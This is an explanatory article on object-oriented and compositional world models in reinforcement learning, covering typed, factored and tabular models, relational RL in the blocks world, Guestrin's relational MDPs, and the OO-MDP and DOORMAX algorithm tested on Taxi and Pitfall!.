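# Object-oriented and compositional world models in reinforcement learning agents

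## What it means for a world model to have types and instances

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Some agents also contain a world model, which predicts what will happen next given the current state and an action. An object-oriented world model represents the surroundings as a set of objects, each an instance of some type, and stores one description of behavior per type, so the same description covers every key in a scene. Such a model is compositional if it makes predictions about unfamiliar scenes by recombining parts it already has. The idea predates deep learning. *Generalizing Plans to New Environments in Relational MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2003) used it to plan in a computer war game. More recent systems try to find the objects, and sometimes the types, in raw images.

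### A grid game as a decision process

The differences between models are easy to count in a small game. The game has a 5 by 5 grid containing an agent, some walls, some keys and one locked door, each starting on a separate tile. The agent has four actions, one step in each direction. It can't step into a wall, through the locked door or off the grid. It picks up a key by stepping onto it. If it walks into the door while holding a key, the door unlocks, and the agent can walk through on its next step. Opening the door earns a reward of 1. The game is a simplified version of *Door Key*, an environment in the Farama Foundation's public package MiniGrid. In *Door Key*, the agent must also reach a green square, and it earns less the longer it takes.

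The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ), where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, describe the Markov assumption that, given the present state, the past does not help predict the next one. Whether this assumption holds depends on what the state includes. If the state left out what the agent is holding, the same grid could precede either an opening door or a failed step, and predicting which would require the history.

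A policy, π(a | s), is a rule for acting that gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it more broadly, with the policy taking in the task and the whole history of observations, since an agent may not see the full state. "With a key in hand and the door to the right, step right" is part of a policy, while "Stepping right from here leaves the agent where it is" is part of a world model and is true whatever the reward is.

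To plan, an agent tries out actions in its world model before taking them. Starting from the current state, it predicts the state after each step of a candidate sequence, such as right, right, up. It then adds up the predicted reward and compares the total with those of other sequences. Ten steps in the grid game allow 4¹⁰ sequences, about a million, so practical planners search only some of them. Predictions are also sometimes wrong. Zhu describes the usual remedy, model predictive control, in which the agent carries out the first action of its best plan, observes the result and plans again.

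The split between policy and model matters most when the reward changes. Suppose the designer starts rewarding the agent for keys instead of the door. A planner can keep its transition rules, swap the reward function and search again, while a policy trained on the door needs more training. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for reuse, but also warns that long imagined sequences drift away from reality and that a planner can exploit errors in its model. According to the paper, model-based reinforcement learning usually counts a reward predictor as part of the world model. For questions about goals, it helps to keep the reward predictor separate, because an agent can predict doors perfectly and still have a reward predictor that responds to something else.

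However, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a policy that is good enough at enough goals determines an approximate world model. Their procedure gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways. The agent's first move shows which way it has the better chance of completing, and many such choices together can be used to estimate the transition probabilities. If the agent handles every goal of up to n successive subgoals with a success rate at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, the error on a transition of probability P is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For P = 0.5, n = 101 and an agent half as successful as the best possible, this bound is 0.1. The proof assumes a finite, fully observed environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumption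 of full observation. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent pursues only the immediately next state, its policy yields no useful bound on the transition probabilities. Even where the procedure works, it produces probabilities over whole states, which do not show whether the agent treats all walls as one kind of thing.

### Three ways to store the same dynamics

If one world model has to work for every possible level on the 25 tiles, its state must include the positions of the walls, even though walls never move.

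The simplest way to store a world model is a table with one entry for each combination of whole state and action. The agent can be on any of 25 tiles, each wall on 25, each key on 25 or in the agent's hand, and the door on 25 tiles and either locked or open. One wall and one key give 25 × 25 × 26 × 50 = 812,500 states, and four actions make that 3.25 million entries. (This includes impossible layouts with two things on one tile. Excluding them shrinks the table, but it still grows rapidly as objects are added.) Another wall multiplies the table by 25 and another key by 26. The agent also can't use what it learns about one entry to fill in another, so after a thousand bumps into walls on a thousand levels, it still has a blank entry for the next level. Even a modest problem needs a large table. The office robot that Boutilier and colleagues use as their example has six features, among them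 its location and whether it is carrying coffee. These give 400 states, so a full transition matrix for a single action would have 160,000 cells.

A factored model splits the state into variables and stores one rule for the next value of each, which depends only on the variables that affect it. In the network of machines in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011), an action on one machine changes only that machine's rule, and everything else follows a default. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) states explicitly that a variable departs from its default behavior only if the action affects it directly. In the grid game, the rule for key 1 is that it goes to the agent's hand if the agent steps onto its tile, and otherwise stays put. With one variable per object, a game with w walls and k keys needs w + k + 2 rules, including one for the agent and one for the door. This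 is far fewer than a model with a separate rule for every state would need. But key 2 still has its own rule with the same content as key 1's, and the agent's rule gets longer with each wall because it must include a separate check for each one.

A typed model stores each rule once, with a variable in place of an object's name. For example, if the agent steps onto the tile of any key K, the agent picks up K. "Key" is a type, and the rule belongs to its type template, the single description that applies to every object of that type. The particular keys on a level are its instances. The agent's rule becomes "a step fails if any wall is on the tile ahead", which stays the same length however many walls there are. Some rules also need relations, which are true-or-false statements about two or more objects, such as "the agent is holding K". According to *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive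 Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019), a key in MiniGrid unlocks a door of the same color, so the rule for unlocking also needs a relation that compares the colors of the key and the door.

| Model of the grid game | 1 wall, 1 key | 2 walls, 1 key | 10 walls, 3 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table over whole states (entries) | 3.25 million | 81.25 million | about 8 × 10²¹ |
| Factored model (rules) | 4 | 5 | 15 |
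| Typed model (rules) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Types save nothing over factoring when there is only one wall and one key. They help when there are several objects of the same type, but this gain depends on the assumption that swapping two walls changes nothing. The other two models don't make this assumption.

Before a typed model can predict anything on a given level, the agent has to ground the model's templates by filling their variables with particular objects, places and times. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014) formally defines grounding as a substitution that maps every variable to an object. Grounding the four templates on the level with ten walls and three keys gives back the fifteen rules of the factored model. So types reduce the storage and experience needed, but they do not by themselves shrink the space a planner has to search. A model that checks every pair of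 the level's fifteen objects for an interaction must check 105 pairs. The number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of objects, which Zidan and colleagues cite as a limit on object-based neural models.

Guestrin and colleagues used classes such as peasant, footman and enemy to carry solutions from small scenarios to larger ones in the war game Freecraft. A schema specifies the variables, transition probabilities and reward of each class, and a "world" lists the objects and their links. Together they determine an ordinary factored MDP. Because a world may have any number of peasants, the chance that a barracks gets finished depends on how many peasants are building it. The researchers also gave every object of a class the same formula for its contribution to future reward. This let them solve a scenario with two peasants and two footmen, which has about 10⁶ combinations of state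 and action, and reuse the solution without replanning in one with nine peasants and three footmen, which has more than 10¹³. Planning directly at the larger size was infeasible. In a separate battle task, a solution computed for three footmen against three enemies also won at four against four, but narrowly lost at five against five. The researchers attribute the loss to enemy positions, which matter more as the armies grow and which their model did not represent.

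### What the instances of a type can share

"Same type" can mean that objects move and interact alike, that the agent recognizes them in the same way, or that they bring the same reward. Two objects can easily match in one of these ways and differ in another.

Objects of the same type in a world model usually share dynamics, which lets an agent learn from less data. *Fast Exploration with Simplified Models and Approximately Optimistic Planning* (Keramati, Whang and colleagues, 2018) assumes that objects of one class have the same transition function, and that each object's next state depends on the action and at most one other object it interacts with. What the agent learns about one wall therefore applies to every wall. The agent earned positive reward in the Atari game *Pitfall!* within 50 episodes, which almost no other method had done without human demonstrations. However, the agent did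 not have to recognize objects, classes or interactions itself, because the researchers supplied the objects, their classes and a test for which objects were interacting.

MiniGrid also gives the agent object types directly, encoding each tile as an object type, color and state. An agent that works from a camera image has to infer that a patch of yellow pixels is a key, and this step can fail even when the rest of the model is correct. Appearance is not always a reliable guide to type, since two keys may look different and open the same door. Behavior isn't either, since a locked door may behave exactly like a wall until the agent has a key, even if the two look different. If the recognizer classifies a door as a wall, the agent won't apply its rule for doors, however accurate that rule is.

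Rewards can also be defined for types. Guestrin and colleagues give the class "enemy" a reward of 10 for each dead enemy. In the grid game, the reward belongs to one event involving a door, and keys are useful only as a means to it. *AXIOM* (2025), which learns simple games from pixels, has one component that parses the image into objects, another that collects patterns of motion such as falling or bouncing, and a third that models interactions together with reward. Two objects can therefore move the same way even if their effects on reward are unrelated.

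### A list of objects is not a typed model

An agent can take a list of objects as input without having a typed world model. *Frog Soup* (2025) uses OCAtari, a tool that turns each frame of an Atari game into a list of objects, each with a category, position, width and height. A standard algorithm such as PPO, which adjusts a policy directly from reward, can train on these lists instead of pixels. The resulting policy maps lists to actions, and nothing in the training requires it to predict what a key or a ball will do.

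In the Atari game *Pong*, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can use the paddle's height to estimate the ball's. Earlier work found that both pixel-based and symbolic agents learn to rely on the opponent's paddle to return the ball. Maps of which pixels influence the agent's choice do not reveal this shortcut, because they highlight the ball as well as both paddles. It shows up only when someone alters the game, for instance by freezing the opponent while the ball is heading for the agent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) built a large set of such variations, most of them simplifications, and every agent they tested did significantly worse on them overall. The symbolic, object-based agents called SCoBots lost the least performance, about 20 percent. Objects in the input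 therefore seem to help, but an agent given the ball's coordinates can still rely on the paddle's instead.

The agents in that comparison choose actions from a learned policy or value estimate, without searching through a typed model, so the result is not evidence against typed planning. It also doesn't show that planning would fix the problem, because a learned model can also contain false regularities. Keramati and colleagues' agent uses tree search to plan with typed rules. Newer neural systems plan over slots, which are vectors that each describe one object. COMET, the agent in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), runs a tree search over predicted slots, and *Slot-MPC* (2026) improves a sequence of actions by following gradients through them. However, a slot doesn't necessarily have a type. It can track one key accurately even if nothing in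 the network marks that key as the same kind of object as another key.

### Two tests for a goal

A goal is supposed to be about an object, a kind of object or a relation in the world, which is called its goal target. In the grid game, the designer intends the target to be the door. Does a typed model make the target easier to find, and does it keep the goal directed at that target?

The identification test is whether an observer can find what an agent's goal refers to. In the whole-state table, the reward is a number attached to many separate entries. In one planning method that Zhu describes, the goal is a vector, and the agent looks for actions that bring its predicted state close to it. Neither has a part that stands for the door. A typed reward rule such as "1 when a door goes from locked to open" does, because it names a type and a change in it. An observer can read the goal from this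 rule if the agent's reward has this form and its symbol "door" picks out doors. Without a readable rule, the observer has to infer the goal from behavior. Richens and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning recovers a goal from a policy and a world model together, but behavior often fits several goals. If the door is on the right-hand edge of every training level, "open the door" and "carry a key to the right-hand edge" may produce the same steps. An agent that had learned the second goal would appear to succeed until the door moved. This is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent but pursues something other than the intended goal.

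The stability test is whether the goal still refers to its target after a change. The world may change, as when a door is repainted or a second one is added, but learning can also change the model's ontology, its stock of types, attributes and relations. In a network-management task, Guestrin and colleagues' program began with a single class of computers and split it into servers, intermediate machines and leaves once their values turned out to differ. *AXIOM* adds components when the existing ones cannot explain what happens on screen and merges redundant ones. If a learner of this sort merged locked doors with walls because both stop the agent, a reward rule written for doors would then apply either to every wall on the level or to nothing.

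## Relational reinforcement learning: values and policies over variables instead of named objects

Relational reinforcement learning (RRL) uses variables instead of named objects in its estimates of how good each action is. Variables can also be used to describe how the world changes, but an RRL agent usually has no world model. Driessens and Džeroski (2004), in *Integrating Guidance into Relational Reinforcement Learning*, credit the method to a 1998 paper by Džeroski, De Raedt and Blockeel.

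### Why named blocks are a problem

Many RRL experiments use the blocks world, an old test problem for planning programs. Each block sits on the floor or on one other block, and can have at most one block directly on top of it. The agent can move any clear block (one with nothing on top) to the floor or onto another clear block. Its goal may be to build a single stack, to put every block on the floor, or to put one particular block on another, which researchers write as on(A,B).

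RRL builds on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. In its simplest form, Q-learning keeps these estimates in a table. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, five have 501 and ten have about 59 million. Even a perfect table for five blocks has no entries for a world with six.

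Replacing the table with a function of a fixed-length vector doesn't help much. The vector could have one entry for each possible support, such as "block 3 is on block 5" or "block 3 is on the floor". That makes 25 entries for five blocks and 36 for six, so a function trained on the shorter vector has no weights for the new entries. Changing the goal is also a problem, even if the number of blocks stays the same. With ten blocks, there are 90 possible goals of putting one block on another. If the agent has learned to put block 3 on block 5, its knowledge is tied to those two names and is of little use for putting block 2 on block 4.

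### A tree that tests variables

RRL represents a state as a set of facts. In one of Driessens and Džeroski's examples, the facts are clear(c), clear(d), on(d,a), on(a,b), on(b,floor) and on(c,floor). Block d is on a, a is on b, and c stands alone. Adding a block just adds facts to the set. Learning then repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays an episode, mostly choosing moves with high estimated Q-values but sometimes trying others.
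2. It works back through the episode and gives each pair of state and action a target value, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Here r is the reward it received, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there.
3. A learning algorithm fits a logical regression tree to these targets, and the agent uses the new tree in the next episode.

Only the last step differs much from ordinary Q-learning. A regression tree puts each example through a series of yes-or-no tests until the example reaches a leaf, which holds the predicted value. In a logical regression tree, the tests use variables. One test might check whether some block X is on A. If so, later tests on that branch can refer to X, such as a test of whether X is clear. On the "no" branch there is no such block, so later tests there can't refer to X.

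Suppose the goal is on(a,c), reaching it earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. From the example state, the best plan is to move d to the floor and then a onto c. The final move has a Q-value of 1 and the one before it 0.9. But the agent computes its targets with the tree from before the episode, so after its first success it has learned only that the final move is good, and it learns the value of the earlier move in a later episode.

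The original system also had a variant, P-learning, which replaces these numbers with a yes-or-no judgment. Once the agent has a Q-tree, it goes through the states it has visited, labels the actions with the highest Q-value "optimal" and the rest "non-optimal", and trains a second tree to predict the label. A complete tree of this kind for on(A,B) appears in a paper by Driessens, Ramon and Croonenborghs, *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning through Goal- and Policy Parametrization*. Its root holds the goal, on(A,B), and the move under consideration, move(C,D). These assign blocks to A, B and C, and a block or the floor to D, before any test takes place. The tests use only the predicates "clear", "above" and "equal". A shorter version, with several tests merged, looks like this:

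- If A and B are both clear, the move is optimal only if it puts A on B.
- If A or B is covered, the move is non-optimal unless C is above A or above B.
- If C is above one of them, the move is optimal unless its destination D is A, B or a block above either.

For the goal on(a,c), moving d to the floor is optimal because d is above a, but moving d onto c is not, because it covers c, where a has to go. If the goal changes to on(b,c), the variable A stands for b, and the same tree gives the moves d to the floor, then a to the floor, then b onto c.

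This tree is correct for any number of blocks. Every block above A or B has to move once, and then A has to move onto B, so the smallest number of moves is the number of those blocks plus one, regardless of how many blocks are elsewhere. The tree picks out exactly the moves that reduce this number.

Q-trees transfer less easily, since their leaves also encode the distance to the goal. With five blocks, on(A,B) is never more than five moves away, so the Q-value of an optimal move is at least 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. With ten blocks, the goal can be ten moves away, which gives 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. A tree trained only on five blocks has seen no optimal moves with values this low, so it may still rank the moves correctly, but this isn't guaranteed. A P-tree avoids this problem, but its labels come from a Q-tree, so it will reproduce any ranking errors in that Q-tree.

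The variables also make part of the goal readable, because anyone can see which blocks currently fill A and B. But the designer supplied that information, and it identifies the goal only if the learned tree uses the two variables correctly. Driessens and colleagues note that this kind of transfer works only between goals with the same structure. A tree for on(A,B) covers every pair of blocks, but it does not specify how to build one tall stack.

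### What the designer supplies and what the learner forgets

The designer of an RRL system must choose which predicates the tree can test. The short tree shown earlier uses the predicate "above", which the designer defines in terms of "on". Without "above", RRL can still find an optimal policy for on(A,B), but the result transfers less easily to worlds with other numbers of blocks. To determine whether C is somewhere above A, the tree would have to test whether C is on A, then whether C is on a block that is on A, and so on, with another test for each level, so taller stacks would need a deeper tree.

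In other domains the predicates contain even more of the solution. For *Tetris*, Driessens and Džeroski gave their tree learner predicates for whether a piece fits at a location, whether it completes a row and how deep the holes are, instead of the raw board. A human player would recognize these as most of what matters in the game. The agent still has to learn how much each one matters, but it didn't discover them, and its tree can't make distinctions that the predicates don't express.

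The original RRL system was also inefficient because it stored its growing collection of examples and rebuilt the whole tree after each episode. Driessens, Ramon and Blockeel (2001), in *Speeding up Relational Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this procedure with an incremental tree learner called TG. The combined system, RRL-TG, begins with a single leaf. When an example arrives, TG sorts it to a leaf, updates running statistics for every test that could split that leaf, and discards the example. TG splits a leaf when it has received a minimum number of examples and the Q-values of those that pass a test differ significantly from the Q-values of those that fail (Driessens and Džeroski, 2005, *Combining Model-Based and Instance-Based Learning for First Order Regression*). The two new leaves start with empty statistics, so TG loses some of its experience at every split.

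TG also can't undo a bad early split. Learners for ordinary decision trees can store enough statistics to rearrange the tree later, but in a logical tree the number of possible tests grows with the number of variables, so storing statistics for all of them is infeasible. Removing a test can also break later tests that use a variable it introduced. Without the test "some block X is on A", for example, every later test that mentions X loses its meaning. In their paper on transfer, Driessens and colleagues propose operations for repairing a tree, such as replacing a test with a better one, copying the old subtree under both of the new test's branches, and pruning whatever turns out to be useless. They leave open how the learner should decide when to do this. Regression trees are still used for such problems, for example in *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022), which models how a learner can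 acquire relational rules by interacting with its environment.

In their 2004 experiments, Driessens and Džeroski tested agents with ten blocks and gave a reward of 1 only if the agent reached the goal in the fewest possible moves. They also gave some agents demonstrations of optimal play to see how these affected two learners, TG and RIB. They were not trying to compare the learners' performance, and they gave TG more training episodes because it runs faster. RIB builds no tree. It keeps selected examples and predicts a Q-value by averaging theirs, giving more weight to similar examples. It needs a hand-designed similarity measure instead of hand-chosen tests.

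Stacking was fairly easy because about one arrangement in 17 is a single stack, and RRL-TG came close to an optimal policy without demonstrations. Unstacking was much harder. Only one of the 59 million arrangements has every block on the floor, and an agent one move away from it has 73 moves to choose from. Without demonstrations, RRL never received a reward. TG learned nothing useful from 100 demonstrations. It learned something from 500 but improved little afterwards, which the researchers attribute to the statistics it discards at each split. RIB, which retains every optimal Q-value it encounters, performed well with as few as five demonstrations. On on(A,B), neither learner reached the optimal policy, even with 100 demonstrations, although a small tree can represent one.

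More demonstrations could even delay learning. When TG received 100 optimal demonstrations of stacking at the start, it did not improve during those 100 episodes. A plausible explanation is that a learner shown only optimal moves can learn how Q-values differ between states, but not how a good move differs from a bad one in the same state.

In their 2005 experiments, Driessens and Džeroski trained agents on worlds with three to five blocks and tested them on 200 random starting positions with three to ten blocks. Their new learner, Trendi, grows a tree like TG's but runs a separate copy of RIB in each leaf, so splitting a leaf doesn't erase experience. On the on(A,B) goal, Trendi learned more slowly when it had to collect more examples before splitting a leaf, which suggests that adding the tree to RIB helped. The experiments did not test transfer to larger worlds in isolation, because the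 agents also received five demonstrations with ten blocks every 50 episodes.

### Values shared by a class

Guestrin and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. In their relational MDPs, the dynamics are already known for every class of object, and the aim is to plan once for many worlds. They approximate the value V(s) of a state, the discounted reward an agent can expect from there, as a sum with one term for each object. For a world ω,

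V_ω(s) = Σ_C Σ_{o ∈ O_ω(C)} V_C(s_o),

where O_ω(C) is the set of objects of class C in that world, and s_o is the part of the state that matters for object o. This part may include the states of a few related objects. All objects of a class use the same function V_C, but they contribute different amounts if their states differ. A dead footman contributes less than a living one.

In a simplified version of their war game, each footman and each enemy is healthy, wounded or dead. If a footman's term depends on its own health and that of the enemy it is linked to, V_Footman consists of nine numbers and V_Enemy of three. Two footmen against two enemies have 81 joint states, and four against four have 6,561, but the same twelve numbers define the value function for both.

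The researchers find these numbers with a linear program, a type of optimization problem in which the objective and the constraints are all linear. It minimizes a weighted sum of the state values, subject to

V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a.

Without the restriction to class-based terms, the solution would be the exact optimal value function. To cover many worlds, the method samples some of them and applies all their constraints to one shared set of numbers. The solver can handle the very large number of constraints without listing them all because each object depends on only a few others. In a new world, the agent estimates value by adding up the terms for the objects present, then uses the transition model to pick the joint action with the highest immediate reward plus expected next value. It does not have to solve the linear program again.

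Guestrin and colleagues proved that a modest number of sampled worlds is enough. Let V* be the optimal value function, V̂ the class-based solution fitted to all possible worlds, and Ṽ the one fitted to the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖V* − Ṽ‖ ≤ ‖V* − V̂‖ + εR_max,

where R_max is the largest reward for a single object. The number of sampled worlds required grows only polynomially in 1/ε, ln(1/δ), 1/(1 − γ) and the number of parameters, along with two constants that describe how quickly large worlds become rare. The bound limits the error due to sampling, but not the error due to treating all objects of a class alike, which is already part of V̂. The error is also an average, weighted by how likely each world and starting state is. An unusually large world can therefore have a poor value function without violating the theorem.

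The researchers tested the method on simulated computer networks in which a broken machine can affect its neighbors. A network of n machines has 9ⁿ states, or about 10¹⁹ for 20 machines. For each of three network shapes, they fitted a value function to five networks of up to 20 machines and applied it to a new one. This function did almost as well as one computed specifically for the new network with separate parameters for each machine. Splitting the machines into subclasses with a regression tree gave a much better approximation than the original single class.

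In the war game, the shared value function could also produce different tactics in a larger scenario. In the solution for two peasants and two footmen, the agent attacked a strong enemy with two footmen, lost both, and killed it with a third. With nine peasants and three footmen, the agent used the same value function but waited until it had all three footmen before attacking, and only one died. However, people had written the model of the game after consulting an expert, so the computer only had to calculate the values.

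The method is also a poor fit for the blocks world because it assumes that the links between objects stay fixed, whereas every move changes which block is on which. Rewards that depend on how many blocks are arranged together also make the linear program hard to solve efficiently.

None of these systems learns the dynamics. RRL-TG learns values, P-learning adds a policy, and Guestrin and colleagues' program computes values from a model it is given. An RRL agent therefore has no model to plan with, so if the goal changes from stacking blocks to unstacking them, it must learn new values from experience. Instead of relying on a handwritten model, an agent can learn one in the form of rules that link conditions to effects. RRL took its tree learners from inductive logic programming, which finds logical rules that fit examples, and *Object-Oriented Transition Modeling with Inductive Logic Programming*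 (Stella and Loguinov, 2026) uses the same approach to learn transitions.

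## Object-oriented MDPs: transition rules for classes of objects

An agent that learns rules linking conditions to effects needs a language for writing the rules and a way to find out which conditions matter. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) proposed both. Its object-oriented MDP (OO-MDP) describes how objects of each class affect one another, and its DOORMAX algorithm learns these descriptions by acting. On a standard test problem, DOORMAX needed only about one and a half times as much experience in a world with 14 times as many states.

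### Classes, relations and effects

An OO-MDP defines a set of classes, or types of object. Each class has attributes, and each attribute has a set of possible values. An object is an instance of one class, and its state consists of its attribute values. The state of the world is the combination of all the objects' states.

The paper's main example is Taxi, an older test problem. A taxi drives around a 5 by 5 grid, picks up a passenger at one of four marked locations and drops the passenger off at a destination, also one of the four. The taxi's six actions are a step in each direction, a pickup and a drop-off. The four classes are Taxi, Passenger, Destination and Wall. All of them have a position, and Passenger also has a true-or-false attribute, in-taxi. The grid contains one taxi, one passenger, one destination and 26 walls.

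Each relation is defined for a pair of classes, and Taxi uses five. The relation touchN(taxi, wall) is true if a wall is directly north of the taxi, and touchS, touchE and touchW cover the other directions. The fifth relation, "on", is true if two objects are in the same place. All five depend only on the objects' attributes, so they change as objects move, unlike the fixed links in Guestrin and colleagues' relational MDPs.

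An effect is a single operation on a single attribute. It can be arithmetic, such as "add 1 to the taxi's x", or an assignment, such as "set the taxi's x to 3". A condition specifies which terms must be true or false for an action to have a certain effect. Most terms are relations or attribute values, but the designer can add any yes-or-no function of the state. At each step, every condition that holds triggers its effects. If none hold, nothing changes. For example, one rule for the action North is "if no wall touches the taxi to the north, add 1 to the taxi's y", which applies everywhere on the grid.

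### Two steps east

DOORMAX, short for Deterministic Object-Oriented Rmax, records the terms as a string of ones and zeros. Taxi has seven terms. In Diuk and colleagues' worked example, the taxi starts at (2, 4), in the top row, with the passenger on board and a wall to its west. It drives east twice, first to (3, 4) and then to (4, 4).

| Term | Before the first step | Before the second step | Merged |
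|---|---|---|---|
| Wall to the north | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wall to the south | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wall to the east | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wall to the west | 1 | 0 | * |
| Taxi on a waiting passenger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxi on the destination | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passenger in the taxi | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both steps added 1 to x, so DOORMAX merges their conditions, 1001001 and 1000001. It keeps the digits that agree and replaces any others with an asterisk, which matches either value, giving 100*001. The taxi moved east both with and without a wall to its west, so a wall there doesn't affect moving east.

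The merged condition is still too narrow, because it requires a wall to the north and a passenger on board. A successful step east from the middle of the grid removes the wall requirement, and one with an empty taxi removes the passenger requirement. The zero for a wall to the east never becomes an asterisk, because the taxi never drives through a wall. After enough varied steps, the condition becomes \*\*0\*\*\*\*, meaning that the taxi moves east whenever there is no wall to the east.

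Assignment could also explain the same two steps, with the first setting x to 3 and the second setting it to 4. DOORMAX keeps separate predictions for each type of effect and drops a type once it can no longer explain the observations. Suppose the taxi later takes two steps east through open space, both under the condition 0000001, and x becomes 2 and then 3. Assignment would now need two different effects under one condition, so DOORMAX stops using it to explain how East changes x and keeps "add 1".

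DOORMAX separately handles steps on which nothing changes. If the agent tries to drive north from each of the three cells in the example, it hits a wall, and DOORMAX adds 1001001, 1000001 and 1010011 to a list of failure conditions for North. It does not merge them, because an action can fail for unrelated reasons. For example, a drop-off fails if the taxi is at the destination without the passenger, and also if it has the passenger but is somewhere else. Merging those two conditions would put asterisks in the positions for both facts, so the result would also match a successful drop-off.

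To predict what an action will do, DOORMAX first checks whether the current condition is on that action's failure list. If it is, DOORMAX predicts no change. Otherwise, it looks for effects whose conditions match the current one. If it finds none for some attribute, or finds two that conflict, it returns "I don't know", and the planner treats the action as leading to an imaginary state with the highest possible reward. This optimism, which DOORMAX takes from the earlier R-max algorithm, makes the agent seek out situations it can't yet predict, as long as they are close enough to be worth reaching.

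### How often the model lacks an answer

Diuk and colleagues analyze DOORMAX in a framework called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner may return "I don't know", but any prediction it does make must be accurate. Its efficiency is measured by the largest number of times it can return "I don't know". For one action, one attribute and one type of effect, they prove that this number is at most on the order of

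O(nk + k + 1),

where n is the number of terms and k is the largest number of different effects the action can have on the attribute.

In the proof, the agent learns one of three things after each "I don't know". It may see an effect for the first time, which can happen at most k times. It may see one effect more than the k allowed, which can happen only once because DOORMAX then discards that type of effect. Or it may see a familiar effect under a condition that does not match the stored one. At least one digit of the stored condition then becomes an asterisk and never changes back, so this can happen at most n times for each of the k effects, or nk times in total.

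With h possible types of effect, the bound for one action and one attribute becomes h(nk + k + 1) + (h − 1), which does not include the size of the grid. For driving east in Taxi, n is 7, k is 1 and h is 2, so the bound is 19.

However, the bound counts only steps on which something changes. DOORMAX stores each failure condition as a complete combination of terms, so with n terms it may need to fail separately under up to 2ⁿ combinations. Suppose a chest opens only if two particular switches out of 20 are on. Three quarters of the settings, or 786,432, leave it shut, and an unlucky agent could try all of them first. Diuk and colleagues acknowledge this worst case and note that a variant of another algorithm, SLF-Rmax, has a worst-case bound of O(nᴹ), where M is the largest number of terms in a condition. For the chest, nᴹ is 400. They expect DOORMAX to be faster in many ordinary problems,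 and suggest running the two in parallel.

The proof also assumes that each effect has only one condition. Suppose a gate opens if either of two switches is on. If the agent opens it once with only the first switch on (10) and once with only the second on (01), DOORMAX merges these into \*\*, which predicts that the gate will also open with both switches off. If the agent has not tried that setting, DOORMAX makes a wrong prediction instead of returning "I don't know". The failure list corrects this mistake once the agent tries the setting and nothing happens, but the KWIK guarantee has already failed.

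### Taxi and *Pitfall!*

Diuk and colleagues compared DOORMAX with Factored-Rmax, which also explores optimistically but uses a factored model. They gave Factored-Rmax the correct dependencies between variables and two helpful features: whether the passenger is in the taxi and whether the taxi is at the destination. The original grid has 500 states, and a larger 10-by-10 version with eight marked locations has 7,200. The researchers counted the steps each agent took before its policy was optimal from six test positions, and averaged the counts over 100 runs.

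| | 5 by 5 grid | 10 by 10 grid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 500 | 7,200 | 14.4 |
| Factored-Rmax, steps | 1,676 | 19,866 | 11.85 |
| DOORMAX, steps | 529 | 821 | 1.55 |
| Factored-Rmax, time per step | 43.59 ms | 306.71 ms | 7.03 |
| DOORMAX, time per step | 13.88 ms | 293.72 ms | 21.16 |

Factored-Rmax uses the fact that the taxi's next x depends on its current x and y, but it still has to learn what East does in each of the 25 or 100 cells. DOORMAX applies what it has learned about other walls to a new one. This advantage comes partly from the designer, who supplied the relation touchE(taxi, wall) to represent a wall next to the taxi on its east side. DOORMAX still had to learn which of seven terms mattered for driving east.

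Class-level rules speed up planning much less than they speed up learning. On the larger grid, DOORMAX needed almost as much time per step as Factored-Rmax, but its total time was about four minutes, compared with an hour and 40 minutes for Factored-Rmax, because it took far fewer steps.

The researchers also tested DOORMAX on the first screen of *Pitfall!*, in which the character Man must cross from left to right, jumping over a hole and a log. An emulator ran the original game, and a simple program identified objects by color. There were six classes (Man, Hole, Ladder, Log, Wall and Tree), each with a position, a width and a height, and Man also had a direction. The researchers added diagonal versions of the touch relations to handle getting on and off ladders. They defined seven actions, such as WalkRight and JumpRight, each running for a fixed sequence of frames.

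DOORMAX learned an optimal policy in a single run of 494 actions, or 4,810 frames, including some spent exploring underground. After a restart, Man crossed the screen in 94 actions, the fewest possible. Some of the learned rules are easy to read. For example, if Man is on a ladder, Up adds 8 to y, and if Man touches a wall to the east, WalkRight does nothing. Others are specific to this setup. If Man is facing right, JumpRight adds 214 to x, because a whole jump counts as one action. The agent learned impressively fast, but the experiment doesn't test transfer to new screens, since the screen always starts the same way and nothing in it is random.

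### Actions with random outcomes

DOORMAX assumes that each action has a single outcome in each state. If the taxi's wheels sometimes slipped, the same action could have different effects under the same condition, and DOORMAX would discard correct rules. OO-MDPs can describe random transitions, but Diuk and colleagues had no provably efficient way to learn them.

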